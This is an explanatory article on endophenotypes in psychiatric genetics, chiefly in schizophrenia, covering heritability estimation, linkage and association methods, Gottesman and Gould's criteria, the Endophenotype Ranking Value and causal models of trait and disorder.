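# Endophenotypes in psychiatric genetics and how the concept fared

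## How geneticists look for the causes of psychiatric disorders

An endophenotype is a heritable trait that researchers can measure in the laboratory and that is more common than usual both in people with a psychiatric disorder and in their unaffected relatives. One well-known example is trouble following a moving dot smoothly with the eyes, which is common in people with schizophrenia and fairly common in their parents and siblings. Around 2000, many psychiatric geneticists hoped that such traits lay on the path from genes to illness and had simpler genetics than the illness itself. If so, genes linked to the trait might be easier to find than genes linked to the diagnosis, which earlier searches had failed to find. Much larger studies have since given that hope little support, and researchers still disagree about how endophenotypes are useful.

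The hope grew out of a difficulty in genetics that schizophrenia illustrates. About one person in a hundred develops the disorder, which involves delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking and usually begins in early adulthood.

### Heritability and liability

Schizophrenia runs in families. A patient's parents, siblings and children are 6.4 times as likely as the general population to develop it, and second-degree relatives such as grandchildren are 2.4 times as likely, according to a 2026 review, *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms*. But relatives share homes as well as genes, so geneticists usually study twins to separate the two influences. Identical twins carry the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. According to the same review, the chance that a patient's twin also has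 schizophrenia is 33% for identical twins and 7% for fraternal twins. Older studies found higher rates for identical twins, between 41% and 65%, and rates of 0% to 28% for fraternal twins, according to an earlier review cited in *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia*.

Geneticists use such comparisons to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning the separate effects of individual alleles added together. (An allele is one of the alternative forms of a stretch of DNA.) A heritability of 80% means that these differences account for 80% of the variation in that population, not that genes cause 80% of any one patient's illness. The figure can change if the population's circumstances change.

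Geneticists estimate the heritability of a trait like height from the correlation between relatives. They cannot do this directly for a diagnosis, which a person either has or does not have. Falconer (1965), in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, addressed this problem by assuming that everyone has some amount of an unobserved quantity, liability, and that the disease appears in people whose liability passes a threshold. Liability includes both inborn tendency and outside circumstances. Falconer assumed that it follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. He regarded this as a choice of scale more than a claim about biology, though it does rule out diseases determined by a single gene of large effect.

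With that in place, two incidences are enough for an estimate. Suppose that 1% of the population has schizophrenia. Tables of the normal distribution then put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the population's mean liability, and the average patient 2.67 above it. If the incidence among first-degree relatives is 6.4%, the threshold lies only 1.52 standard deviations above their own mean, so their mean is about 0.80 higher than the population's. Falconer divided the relatives' excess by the patients' excess:

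b = (x_g − x_r) / a = (2.33 − 1.52) / 2.67 ≈ 0.30

Here x_g and x_r are the distances from mean to threshold in the population and in the relatives, and a is how far the patients' mean liability exceeds the population mean. First-degree relatives share half their genes, so heritability is twice b, or about 60%. This estimate is rough. It drops to 50% if the population incidence is 0.5% and the ratio stays at 6.4, and any shared family environment that raises risk will inflate it.

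Twin data allow a separate estimate of that shared environment. Sullivan, Kendler and Neale (2003), in *Schizophrenia as a Complex Trait*, pooled 12 twin studies and split the variance in liability into an additive genetic part (a², not to be confused with Falconer's a), a part due to environment that twins share (c²), and a remainder peculiar to each twin (e²). Identical twins have all of the genetic part in common and fraternal twins half of it, which gives two equations for the correlations in liability:

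r(identical) = a² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½a² + c²

The pooled correlations were 0.92 and 0.52. Doubling the difference between them gives an a² of 0.80, which leaves 0.12 for c² and 0.08 for e². The full model, fitted to all the studies at once, gave estimates of 81% for heritability (95% confidence interval 73% to 90%) and 11% for shared environment.

That 81% became a standard figure, but the data behind it are uneven. Only four of the 12 studies met all the quality criteria Sullivan and colleagues had originally set, and the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Still, the better and weaker studies gave almost the same heritability, 77% and 78%. In *Mapping the heritability of disease*, Auning, Trabjerg and colleagues (2026) estimated heritability for hundreds of conditions from Danish health registers. They compared same-sex twin pairs, some of which are identical,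 with opposite-sex pairs, none of which are, so they did not need to know which twins were identical. They list schizophrenia spectrum disorders among the traits that consistently rank as most heritable across studies.

So the case for a large genetic contribution is good. But twin studies cannot identify any specific gene, as Sullivan and colleagues themselves pointed out.

### One gene or many

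How geneticists search for the genes behind a psychiatric disorder depends on how many there are. Early theorists hoped for one. Ernst Rüdin's 1916 family study failed to find the simple ratios that Gregor Mendel's laws predict for a single gene, but weaker versions of the single-gene idea survived. *Genetics of Schizophrenia*, a review of the field, recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl, for instance, believed that one gene was necessary and that many others modified its action.

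Gottesman and Shields (1967), in *A polygenic theory of schizophrenia*, adapted Falconer's threshold model to schizophrenia. They proposed instead that many alleles each add a little to liability, and that no single one is necessary or sufficient for the illness. In later usage, polygenicity is the number or proportion of variants that affect a trait. It is very low for a disease caused by one faulty gene and very high for height. The proposal fitted the family data, but Elston (1970) objected that all the published evidence for it could equally well support a single major gene. Family patterns alone would not settle the matter, so geneticists had to look at DNA.

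### Linkage

Linkage analysis was the first method that could search the whole genome. When eggs and sperm form, paired chromosomes swap segments, so a child receives a mix of each parent's two copies. Sites close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, while sites far apart separate half the time. Researchers therefore study families with several ill members and look for a marker (a variable site whose position they know) that is inherited along with the illness. If they find one, a causal gene probably lies nearby.

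The LOD score measures how strong the evidence is. It is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods:

LOD = log₁₀ [ L(θ) / L(½) ]

where θ is the chance that marker and disease gene separate in one transmission, and ½ is the value for sites that have nothing to do with each other. Take ten transmissions in which the marker and the disease gene never separate. If they sit side by side, that outcome is certain. If they are unlinked, its probability is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. The LOD score is then 3.01, just over the conventional cut-off of 3, which stands for odds of a thousand to one.

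Linkage analysis can require as few as ten informative transmissions, and it worked very well for disorders that follow Mendel's rules. Geneticists used it to establish the genetic basis of Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis. However, it depends on an allele of large effect. When an allele raises risk only slightly, some ill members of a family will not carry it, and when it is common, it may enter the same family through several ancestors. Both make it harder to trace the allele and the illness together through a family.

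Risch and Merikangas (1996), in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, calculated how poorly linkage studies detect alleles with small effects. They considered pairs of ill siblings, who would share a given parental allele 50% of the time by chance. If half of all chromosomes carry a risk allele and each copy multiplies risk by 4, the sharing rises to 57.6%, and researchers need about 300 families to detect it. If each copy multiplies risk by only 1.5, the sharing is 51.0%, and they need almost 18,000.

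### Candidate genes

Association studies take a more direct approach, testing whether a particular allele is more common in people with the disorder than in people without it. Until the 2000s researchers could afford to test only a handful of variants, and they chose them from genes they already had biological reason to suspect. In schizophrenia they mainly suspected dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, so many groups tested *DRD2*, the gene for one of the receptors that dopamine binds to.

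A modest sample is enough to detect a large effect. With 200 patients and 200 controls, a common allele that multiplies the odds of illness by 1.5 has about an 80% chance of reaching the usual significance threshold of P < 0.05. If the allele multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the chance is about 10%. One in twenty variants with no effect will also pass this threshold, so when researchers test many variants in small samples and publish the hits, many of those hits are false. Differences in ancestry between patients and controls can produce more false hits, because allele frequencies vary between populations for reasons unrelated to disease.

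Genetic association studies had a poor record from early on. Risch (2000) described how researchers tested blood groups for association with many diseases soon after the groups were discovered, but seldom replicated their findings. The ABO groups showed consistent associations with some traits only after researchers had studied tens of thousands of subjects, and those associations were weak. Munafò and Flint (2014), in *The genetic architecture of psychophysiological phenotypes*, saw the same pattern in behavioural studies from the 1990s onward. After a first positive report, other studies would replicate the finding, partly replicate it or fail to, and the evidence for the association would shrink as their results came in.

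### Genome-wide association

Risch and Merikangas drew a different lesson from the weakness of linkage. They proposed testing variants across the whole genome for association, instead of guessing which genes to test. Testing so many variants produces many false positives unless the significance threshold is strict. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5% across a million tests, researchers must divide 0.05 by a million, which gives the threshold that genome-wide association studies (GWAS) still use, P below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

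Even at that strict threshold, association is much more powerful than linkage for common alleles. Risch and Merikangas used a test that counts how often a parent with one copy of the risk allele passes it to an ill child, which would be 50% of the time by chance. The table gives their results for an allele found on half of all chromosomes, with enough families for an 80% chance of detection.

| Risk multiplied, per copy, by | Allele sharing between ill siblings | Families needed for linkage | Transmission to an ill child | Families needed for association |
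|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 297 | 80.0% | 103 |
| 2 | 52.6% | 2,498 | 66.7% | 340 |
| 1.5 | 51.0% | 17,997 | 60.0% | 949 |

In the bottom row, the allele shifts transmission by ten percentage points but sibling sharing by only one, and that gap accounts for most of the difference in sample size. The figures are best cases because they assume that researchers test the causal variant or one perfectly correlated with it. Both methods need larger samples to detect rare alleles. If 1% of chromosomes carry the allele and it doubles risk, an association study needs 5,823 families and a linkage study needs 296,710.

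The proposal could not be carried out right away because genome-wide association studies became practical only around 2005. They have now found hundreds of common variants associated with schizophrenia, but these mostly have effects well below the 1.5 in the table, so the studies needed tens of thousands of participants.

GWAS also introduced terms that are needed to follow the argument over endophenotypes. For a measured trait, a variant's effect size is the share of the trait's variance that it explains. If an allele has frequency p and each copy shifts the trait by β standard deviations, the share is 2p(1 − p)β², so a variant with a frequency of 50% and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation explains 0.5%. That is a fairly large effect by current standards. Munafò and Flint cite a variant in a group of nicotine-receptor genes that explains 1% of the variation in how many cigarettes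 smokers smoke per day, which is among the more reliable findings in behavioural genetics. For a diagnosis, researchers more often report an odds ratio.

A polygenic score adds up many such small effects in one person. For each variant, researchers multiply the number of risk alleles the person carries (none, one or two) by a weight estimated by a GWAS, and add the results. Someone with two copies of an allele weighted 0.05 and one copy of an allele weighted 0.02 scores 0.12 on those two variants. In Falconer's terms, the score estimates only part of a person's liability. Auning and colleagues found that common variants accounted on average for 27.2% of the additive genetic variance in the psychiatric disorders they examined. Geneticists call the rest "missing heritability", and in their Danish data it was especially large for schizophrenia spectrum disorders.

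Pleiotropy means that one gene or variant affects more than one trait. The psychologist Philip Holzman, for example, suggested that a single dominant gene might produce schizophrenia in one member of a family and an eye-movement disorder in another. Genetic correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how consistently variants across the whole genome push two traits in the same direction. If every allele that raised the risk of schizophrenia raised the risk of bipolar disorder in proportion, the correlation would be 1. Two traits can share many variants and still have a genetic correlation near zero if about half of the shared effects run in the same direction and half in opposite directions. Pleiotropy therefore does not guarantee a genetic correlation, and neither shows that one trait causes the other.

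### The position around 2000

Psychiatric geneticists took up endophenotypes before any of the genome-wide results existed. Schizophrenia had a heritability of around 80%, but Gottesman and Gould (2003) wrote in *The Endophenotype Concept in Psychiatry* that a "legion" of linkage and association studies had made little progress in identifying any gene. Their chart of schizophrenia research shows a dozen or so suspected chromosome regions and several candidate genes, including those for neuregulin, dysbindin and the enzyme catechol-O-methyltransferase (COMT). But as late as 2006, no variant had a clear association with any mental illness, according to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*.

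There were two explanations, and they called for different remedies. One was that the effects were too small to detect in the samples. The failure of linkage supported this explanation. *The daunting polygenicity of mental illness* argues that it allowed geneticists to reject the hypothesis of one or a few high-risk alleles within affected families, which partly answered Elston. The remedy would then be to study more people and more variants, as Risch and Merikangas had estimated the requirements for doing. Gottesman and Gould thought the problem lay at least partly in the diagnosis. Psychiatrists define schizophrenia by symptoms and behaviour, and patients who share the diagnosis may have quite different things wrong with them. If so, a larger sample would still mix different conditions, and geneticists would do better to measure something closer to the genes.

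## Gottesman and Gould's proposal and its criteria

Gottesman and Gould called such measures endophenotypes, a word from the study of insects. Biologists use "phenotype" for an organism's observable characteristics and "genotype" for its genetic make-up. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen drew the distinction in 1909, after finding that beans with the same genotype could look different and beans with different genotypes could look alike. In 1966 John and Lewis, who studied insect chromosomes, wrote that the geographical distribution of grasshoppers depended on a feature not visible in their outward form, or "exophenotype". They called this feature the endophenotype, "not the obvious and external but the microscopic and internal".

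Gottesman and Shields borrowed the word "endophenotype" for psychiatry in a 1972 book on twins and schizophrenia and a 1973 paper. They used it to mean an internal phenotype that a biochemical test or a microscope could reveal. At the end of the book, they hoped for a trait that would distinguish schizophrenia from other psychoses and be present in every patient's identical twin, whether or not the twin was ill. Since most identical twins of patients do not have schizophrenia, a trait present in all of them would match the genotype more closely than the diagnosis does.

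Few researchers took up the idea at first. Gottesman and Gould searched MEDLINE, an index of medical papers, and found 16 entries for "endophenotype" from before 2000 and 62 from 2000 to 2002. They attributed the revival to the poor results of genetic studies based on diagnoses. Researchers also had much better tools by then, especially for imaging the brain.

### The argument for simpler genetics

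Gottesman and Gould based their 2003 argument on the complexity of the brain. Liver cells are nearly identical, whereas brain cells differ in which genes are active, in their shape and in their thousands of connections, and experience changes them further. Behaviour depends on all of these cells and connections together, so many biological steps separate any one gene from a psychiatric diagnosis, which rests on behaviour. Gottesman and Gould reasoned that a laboratory measure of one more elementary process should involve fewer steps. Fewer genes might therefore affect it, and geneticists should find each one more easily.

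The last of these steps is sound if heritability stays the same. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 50% and all the variants behind it have equal effects. If there are ten variants, each explains 5% of the variance, and a genome-wide study needs about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a given one. If there are a thousand, each explains 0.05%, and the study needs about 80,000 people for the same chance.

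It is much less certain that a simpler trait has fewer genes. Gottesman and Gould drew the number of genes, the complexity of the phenotype and the difficulty of genetic analysis as rising together, but they presented this as theory, and nobody in 2003 could count the genes behind a psychiatric endophenotype to check it. Height, for example, is easy to measure, yet a very large number of variants affect it. A defender of the argument could answer that "simple" refers to the biology behind a trait, not the ease of measuring it, but researchers would then need a way to judge how simple the biology is before they know the genes.

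Gottesman and Gould wrote that endophenotypes would "ideally have monogenic roots", meaning that a single gene would control each one, but they thought many would probably be polygenic. Evidence that many genes affect an endophenotype therefore does not refute their argument. The argument does require endophenotypes to be influenced by fewer genes than the disorders are, or by genes with larger effects.

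Gottesman and Gould could cite only modest results. In one of their examples, Gasperoni and colleagues gave four cognitive tests to Finnish fraternal twin pairs in which only one twin had schizophrenia. Scores on the visual working memory test showed linkage (p = 0.007) to a region of chromosome 1 that earlier studies of schizophrenia had suggested, but scores on the other three tests did not. This evidence was well short of the conventional threshold, a LOD score of 3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001. Gottesman and Gould wanted the finding replicated in a larger and less isolated population.

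### The five criteria

An unusual laboratory result in patients may have nothing to do with genes. Gottesman and Gould therefore reserved the word "endophenotype" for traits that show signs of being heritable, and used "biological marker" for differences without a genetic basis. They adapted four of their criteria from a list Gershon and Goldin published in 1986 and took the criterion about unaffected relatives from a 1998 review by Leboyer and colleagues.

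| Criterion | What it rules out | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is associated with the illness in the population | Traits that have no connection with the illness | Compare patients with unrelated healthy people |
| The trait is heritable | Traits that come only from circumstances, such as an injury | Compare identical with fraternal twins |
| The trait is mostly state-independent: people have it whether or not the illness is active | Passing effects of an episode | Test the same patients during an episode and after recovery |
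| The trait and the illness co-segregate, or occur together, within families | Traits that run in patients' families for unrelated reasons | Compare ill and well members of the same families |
| Patients' unaffected relatives have the trait more often than the general population | Effects of the illness or its treatment | Compare patients' healthy relatives with healthy people from other families |

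The comparison with unaffected relatives matters most when patients take medication. Suppose a drug for schizophrenia slows reactions. Patients taking it will react more slowly than healthy people, even between episodes. Within families, slow reactions will go together with illness, because only the ill members take the drug. Reaction speed may also be heritable for reasons unrelated to schizophrenia. Slow reactions would then meet the first four criteria in the table, but the patients' healthy siblings, who do not take the drug, would react at normal speed.

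The co-segregation criterion and the criterion about relatives limit each other. A trait cannot co-segregate with the illness if every member of a family has it, but if only the ill members have it, researchers cannot use it to detect inherited risk in the others. They therefore look for a gradient in which patients deviate most from normal and their healthy relatives deviate less.

Prepulse inhibition was one of the candidate endophenotypes Gottesman and Gould discussed in 2003. People startle at a sudden loud noise, but they usually startle less if a weaker sound comes just before it. The weaker sound reduces the startle less in people with schizophrenia, a finding Gottesman and Gould considered relatively reproducible. The evidence for the other criteria was weaker. Researchers had reported the abnormality in patients' relatives, but Gottesman and Gould wanted more extensive testing, and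 the genetic evidence they cited came from inbred animals. They still called prepulse inhibition promising, and said that few candidates for any psychiatric disorder had met all the criteria. They also discussed eye tracking and P50 suppression, a measure of the brain's response to repeated sounds.

### Long QT syndrome

Gottesman and Gould's main evidence that the strategy could work came from cardiology. In long QT syndrome, the heart muscle takes too long to recharge electrically between beats. Some people with it faint, and some die suddenly when the heart loses its rhythm. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows the delay as a longer QT interval, which is the time from the start of the main heartbeat signal to the end of recharging.

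Geneticists who rely on symptoms will miss many carriers of the mutations that cause long QT syndrome. According to *LONG QT SYNDROME 1; LQT1*, an entry in the OMIM catalogue of genetic disorders, Vincent and colleagues (1992) used linkage to identify 83 carriers among 199 members of affected families. Only 63% of the carriers had ever fainted, and 5% had survived a cardiac arrest.

Such errors greatly weaken linkage analysis. If ten carriers each inherited a nearby marker along with the mutation, and geneticists classify all ten correctly, the LOD score is 3.01. But about four of the ten will never have fainted. If geneticists count those four as non-carriers, the marker and the mutation will appear to have separated four times, and the LOD score falls to about 0.09. Statistical models can allow for carriers without symptoms, but they cannot recover all the lost information.

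Researchers did better when they classified relatives by QT interval, and linkage studies then led them to the genes. Gottesman and Gould wrote that many more carriers have a long QT interval than have symptoms, but the advantage may be smaller than that implies. *The Role of Genetic Testing in the Identification of Young Athletes* reports that 25% to 35% of carriers have a normal QT interval, not far below the 37% who had never fainted in the 1992 study. It notes that some of those with normal intervals may have harmless variants that laboratories mistook for mutations. It also reports that about 15% of the general population has an interval above the usual upper limit of 0.44 seconds, so even this measure is an imperfect guide to genotype.

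The search succeeded largely because of the genetics of the syndrome. By 2000 geneticists had implicated five genes in its dominant form, in which one faulty copy is enough to cause the syndrome, according to *Spectrum of mutations in long-QT syndrome genes* (2000). Most cases come from three of them. *Founder mutations characterise the mutation panorama in 200 Swedish index cases* lists 100 unrelated patients with a known long QT mutation, 98 of whom had it in *KCNQ1*, *KCNH2* or *SCN5A*. A single mutation can have a very large effect. *Protective effect of KCNH2 single nucleotide polymorphism K897T in LQTS families* describes a seven-generation Utah family of more than 300 people in which the affected members who were tested had a change to one DNA letter in *KCNQ1*, and the unaffected members did not.

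The QT interval is also very close to the genetic defect. The three genes code for channels that let potassium or sodium through the membranes of heart cells, and these currents control how the heart recharges. The ECG even gives some indication of which gene is faulty. *ECG T-wave patterns in genetically distinct forms* compared 153 members of six families and found a somewhat different pattern for each of three genotypes. In carriers of *SCN5A* mutations, the part of the signal that marks recharging began unusually late.

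Long QT syndrome is a weaker precedent for schizophrenia than it first appears, because a single gene caused the disorder within each family. The ECG helped researchers see who carried the gene, but it did not turn a disorder with many genes into a trait with few. Linkage had also worked for other successful examples that Gottesman and Gould gave, including an inherited form of intestinal polyps and a disorder of excess iron.

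Common diseases provided a different kind of precedent. Patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol may all complain of fatigue, but a blood test or a pressure cuff will distinguish these diseases. This supports the other argument for endophenotypes, that a diagnosis based on symptoms may mix several conditions. A measurement can help separate them even if a great many genes affect it.

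### Changes to the criteria

Gould and Gottesman soon qualified state independence. They allowed that researchers may have to compare people with others of the same age, and that some traits appear only under a challenge. In a glucose tolerance test, for example, a person drinks a sugar solution and the doctor measures how well the body clears it. *Endophenotype trait domains for advancing gene discovery in autism spectrum disorder* does not include state independence in its summary of the pair's later criteria. It does include reliable measurement and an association with severity among patients. Severity is compatible with state independence only if it means lasting differences between patients, rather than changes in one patient's illness over time.

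The 2003 list left out reliability, which was a serious omission. Kendler and Neale (2010), in *Endophenotype*, noted that repeated measurements on some brain-imaging tasks correlate below 0.30. Since random error is not heritable, the heritability of such a score cannot be above 30%, however strongly genes influence the process behind it.

Kendler and Neale also reproduced a list by Cannon and Keller that differs considerably from Gottesman and Gould's. Cannon and Keller kept heritability, but added that endophenotypes should vary continuously in the general population, that each complex disorder should have many of them, and that researchers should ideally measure them at several levels of analysis. They also wanted endophenotypes to be associated with the causes of a disorder rather than its effects. Kendler and Neale pointed out that a trait that merely reflects genetic risk can also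 meet the 2003 criteria, so those criteria cannot establish that a trait is a cause.

Cannon and Keller also expected genetically related disorders to share endophenotypes, which is nearly the reverse of what Gottesman and Shields had hoped for in 1972. The five criteria of 2003 did not require a trait to be specific to one disorder. Gottesman and Gould knew that prepulse inhibition is also abnormal in obsessive-compulsive disorder and Huntington's disease, and did not reject it for that reason. If schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share many risk variants, a trait that reflects those variants should appear in both. But a trait found in many disorders does little to explain why a person develops one of them and not another.

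Some researchers now deliberately look for shared traits. *Transdiagnostic Neurocognitive Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia, Bipolar I Disorder* pooled data on twins and siblings and applied a series of criteria to cognitive tests. In the analysis of bipolar I disorder, the form that involves full manic episodes, several measures failed because their heritability was below 10% or not statistically significant, and another failed because people's scores did not correlate significantly with their own diagnosis. Two that remained had only weak genetic correlations with the disorder: −0.20 for IQ and 0.24 for errors in a test of spatial working memory.

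Researchers also used the word loosely. Gottesman and Gould had treated "intermediate phenotype" as a synonym of "endophenotype", and other authors added "biomarker". In *Thinking clearly about the endophenotype-intermediate phenotype-biomarker distinctions in developmental psychopathology research* (2013), Lenzenweger objected that the three terms are not interchangeable. He preferred "endophenotype" for laboratory studies of inherited risk. He used "biomarker" for any objectively measured antecedent or consequence of a normal or diseased process, or a response to treatment, so a biomarker need not be heritable. He wanted to restrict "intermediate phenotype" to its original sense in genetics, where it describes offspring that fall between two parental types, such as pink flowers from red and white parents. Many psychiatric researchers still use it for a trait they assume lies on the causal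 path from gene to disorder.

### The Endophenotype Ranking Value

*Arguments for the Sake of Endophenotypes* (Glahn, Knowles and colleagues, 2014), which Gottesman co-authored, defined endophenotypes more broadly, as measurable biomarkers that correlate with an illness at least partly because the same genes influence both. Simpler genetics was now only one of the ways endophenotypes might help. A continuous measure might also add statistical power because it ranks people whom a diagnosis puts into the same category.

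A definition this broad admits a great many traits. Glahn and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of possible measures, including the activity of individual genes and the levels of individual proteins, and they recommended an automatic way of ranking them. The Endophenotype Ranking Value (ERV) combines the heritability of the disorder, the heritability of the trait and the genetic correlation between them, ρ_g:

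ERV = | √h²(disorder) × √h²(trait) × ρ_g |

If the disorder has a heritability of 0.8, the trait has a heritability of 0.5 and the genetic correlation is 0.3, the value is 0.894 × 0.707 × 0.3, or about 0.19. The vertical bars remove any minus sign because a trait that falls as risk rises is as useful as one that rises with it.

The endophenotype ranking value (ERV) measures how much of the correlation between two traits comes from shared genes, which is why some researchers call it "bivariate heritability", according to *Cocktail-party listening and cognitive abilities show strong pleiotropy*. When one of the traits is a disorder, the correlation is with liability to it. In Falconer's model, if 1% of the population has the disorder, the average patient's liability is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With an ERV of 0.19, and no other reason for the trait and the disorder to go together,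 patients would on average differ from the population on the trait by 0.19 × 2.67, or about half a standard deviation. Their siblings, who share half their genes, would differ by about a quarter. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at P < 0.05, researchers would need about 60 patients and 60 controls, or about 250 siblings and 250 controls.

The value can in principle range from 0 to 1, but it cannot exceed the square root of the disorder's heritability. *Transcriptome-wide association study reveals two genes that influence mismatch negativity* calculated an ERV for the brain's response to an unexpected sound in a repetitive series. The study used a schizophrenia heritability of 0.20, which counts only the contribution of measured common variants, so the ERV could not exceed 0.447. In the example above, replacing 0.8 with 0.20 would halve the result to about 0.09. Rankings therefore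 mean little unless researchers estimate heritability the same way for every trait, and a single value does not show whether a trait is a good endophenotype.

The bipolar results show how heritability can change a ranking. Shared genes contributed −0.15 to the correlation between IQ and the disorder and 0.12 to the correlation for spatial memory errors. The ERVs are the absolute values of these contributions. IQ ranks higher despite its weaker genetic correlation because it is more heritable. However, the 95% confidence intervals, 0.07 to 0.24 for IQ and 0.03 to 0.21 for memory errors, overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. The usual significance test does not settle such comparisons because, as *Endophenotype-Informed Association Analyses for Liver Fat Accumulation and Metabolic Dysfunction* explains, it tests only whether the genetic correlation differs from zero.

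The formula also has no term for the number of genes. Two traits with the same heritability and the same genetic correlation with schizophrenia receive the same ERV, even if ten variants affect one and ten thousand affect the other. Researchers can use the ranking to find traits that share genes with a disorder, but they have to test separately whether those traits are genetically simpler.

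## Two causal models: the trait as a sign of risk and the trait as a cause

Variants of the *MC1R* gene give people red hair and also make their skin burn easily, an example of pleiotropy. Red hair is therefore a good sign that someone is at risk of sunburn, but dyeing it does not protect the skin. Walters and Owen pointed out in 2007 that the usual definitions of an endophenotype do not distinguish traits like this from traits that help cause a disorder. In 2010, Kendler and Neale used path diagrams to work out the implications of this point.

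### The two diagrams

In a path diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Kendler and Neale called one of their diagrams the liability-index model:

trait ← genes → disorder

One set of variants affects both the trait and the disorder, by separate routes. The trait reflects a person's risk but does not add to it. They called the other diagram the mediational model:

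genes → trait → disorder

In the mediational model, the variants affect the trait and the trait affects the disorder, so all of the genetic risk passes through the trait. In both models, other influences also affect the trait and the disorder. Kendler and Neale noted that researchers who speak of intermediate phenotypes rarely state that they assume the mediational model. Walters and Owen wanted to reserve "endophenotype" for traits that fit this model and to call the others something like "biomarkers".

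Both models can explain the evidence that researchers usually offer for an endophenotype. Consider the P300, a brain wave that peaks about 300 milliseconds after a person hears a rare target sound among common ones. Wang, Irizar and colleagues (2023), in *Psychosis Endophenotypes*, report an average height of 13.4 microvolts in healthy controls, 12.1 in patients' unaffected relatives and 10.8 in patients with psychosis. This gradient fits Gottesman and Gould's criteria, and either model would produce the same averages. In the liability-index model, relatives inherit some of the patients' risk variants, which weaken the P300 and separately raise the risk of psychosis. In the mediational model, relatives inherit the same variants, but the variants raise the risk by weakening the brain process behind the P300.

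The other criteria do not distinguish the models either. The trait will be heritable, more common in patients, and found with the illness within families whether or not it is a cause. If genes keep it stable through life, it will also persist between episodes.

The two models predict different effects from changing the trait. Suppose that 1% of the population develops a disorder, and that a treatment improves the trait by one standard deviation in everyone. In the mediational model, if each standard deviation of improvement lowers liability by 0.4 standard deviations, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 2.73 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.3% of people develop the disorder. In the liability-index model, 1% of people still develop it.

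In either model, a healthy person with an abnormal score has a higher risk than average, so doctors could use the trait to decide whom to monitor. But they have a reason to treat the trait itself only if the mediational model is right. Researchers can rarely run the experiment that would show which model is right. Trials of drugs for the brain's alpha-7 receptor, which were meant to improve P50 suppression, were one attempt.

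### Measurement error

The mediational model seems to make another prediction that is easier to test. If genes affect the disorder only through the trait, their effect should be stronger on the trait than on the disorder, because other influences also contribute to the disorder. Kendler and Neale showed that this holds for the trait itself but may not hold for laboratory measurements of it.

Let *a* be the effect of the genes on the true trait and β the effect of the true trait on the disorder, both in standard deviations. Let λ be the accuracy of each measurement, meaning the correlation between the true quantity and what researchers record. Multiplying along the arrows gives the genetic effects that researchers would observe:

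effect on the measured trait = a × λ(trait)

effect on the diagnosis = a × β × λ(disorder)

Since *a* appears in both, it drops out of the comparison. The trait shows the stronger genetic effect when

λ(trait) > β × λ(disorder)

The author manuscript of Kendler and Neale's paper prints this inequality in reverse, evidently by mistake, since their discussion agrees with the version here.

Researchers cannot observe λ directly, but they can estimate it by measuring people twice. Because each measurement has a correlation of λ with the true value, the two measurements have a correlation of λ² with each other. This second correlation is the reliability, so λ is the square root of the reliability. Kendler and Neale collected figures showing that laboratory measures are not always more reliable than diagnoses.

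| Measure | Reliability or stability over time |
|---|---|
| Thickness of the cortex on a brain scan | above 0.95 |
| Diagnosis in a study of Irish families with schizophrenia | 0.94 |
| Neuroticism questionnaire | 0.69 |
| Continuous Performance Test, a test of attention, after one year | 0.65 in patients, 0.72 in healthy people |
| Lifetime major depression, by interview | 0.43 |
| Brain activity on some functional MRI tasks | below 0.30 |

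The Irish diagnoses did well because the researchers combined long interviews with hospital records, which may cover years of a patient's life. A brain-activity measure may come from a single session, and the person's caffeine intake, nicotine withdrawal or stress that day can affect it.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5, that the trait is a functional MRI measure with a reliability of 0.30, and that the diagnosis has a reliability of 0.94. The accuracies are then about 0.55 and 0.97. The observed genetic effect on the trait is 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.27. If β is 0.4, the observed effect on the diagnosis is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.97, or 0.19, which is smaller than the effect on the trait. If β is 0.6, the observed effect on the diagnosis is 0.29, which is larger. The trait lies on the causal path in both cases, but in the second a researcher who ignored measurement error would conclude that it could not.

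A weak genetic association with a noisy measure is therefore poor evidence against mediation. Kendler and Neale recommended measuring each person several times. If the errors on different days are independent, averaging four scans, each with a reliability of 0.30, raises the reliability to about 0.63. The measured genetic effect on the trait would rise from 0.27 to 0.40, well above the effect on the diagnosis. The inequality also leaves out the extra statistical power of a continuous trait.

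### Partial mediation and reverse causation

Both diagrams are too simple. They show a single set of variants affecting both the trait and the disorder, which implies a genetic correlation of 1 or −1, but actual genetic correlations are usually much weaker. In *Splitting schizophrenia*, Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues (2026) used common variants to estimate a genetic correlation of −0.22 between schizophrenia and IQ.

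Kendler and Neale therefore considered partial mediation, in which genes affect the disorder partly through the trait and partly by other routes. If the genes affect the trait by 0.5, the trait affects the disorder by 0.4, and the genes also affect the disorder directly by 0.5, their total effect on the disorder is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.7. Less than a third of that effect goes through the trait. The disorder would show a stronger genetic effect than the trait even if researchers measured both perfectly. Correcting the trait would lower the risk, but most of the inherited risk would remain.

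The illness may also cause the trait. Poor attention might contribute to schizophrenia, but psychosis itself makes it hard to concentrate, and Kendler and Neale suggested that this second effect might be stronger during acute episodes. The criterion about unaffected relatives offers some protection against mistaking a result of the illness for a cause, but a patient's poor attention could still be partly one and partly the other.

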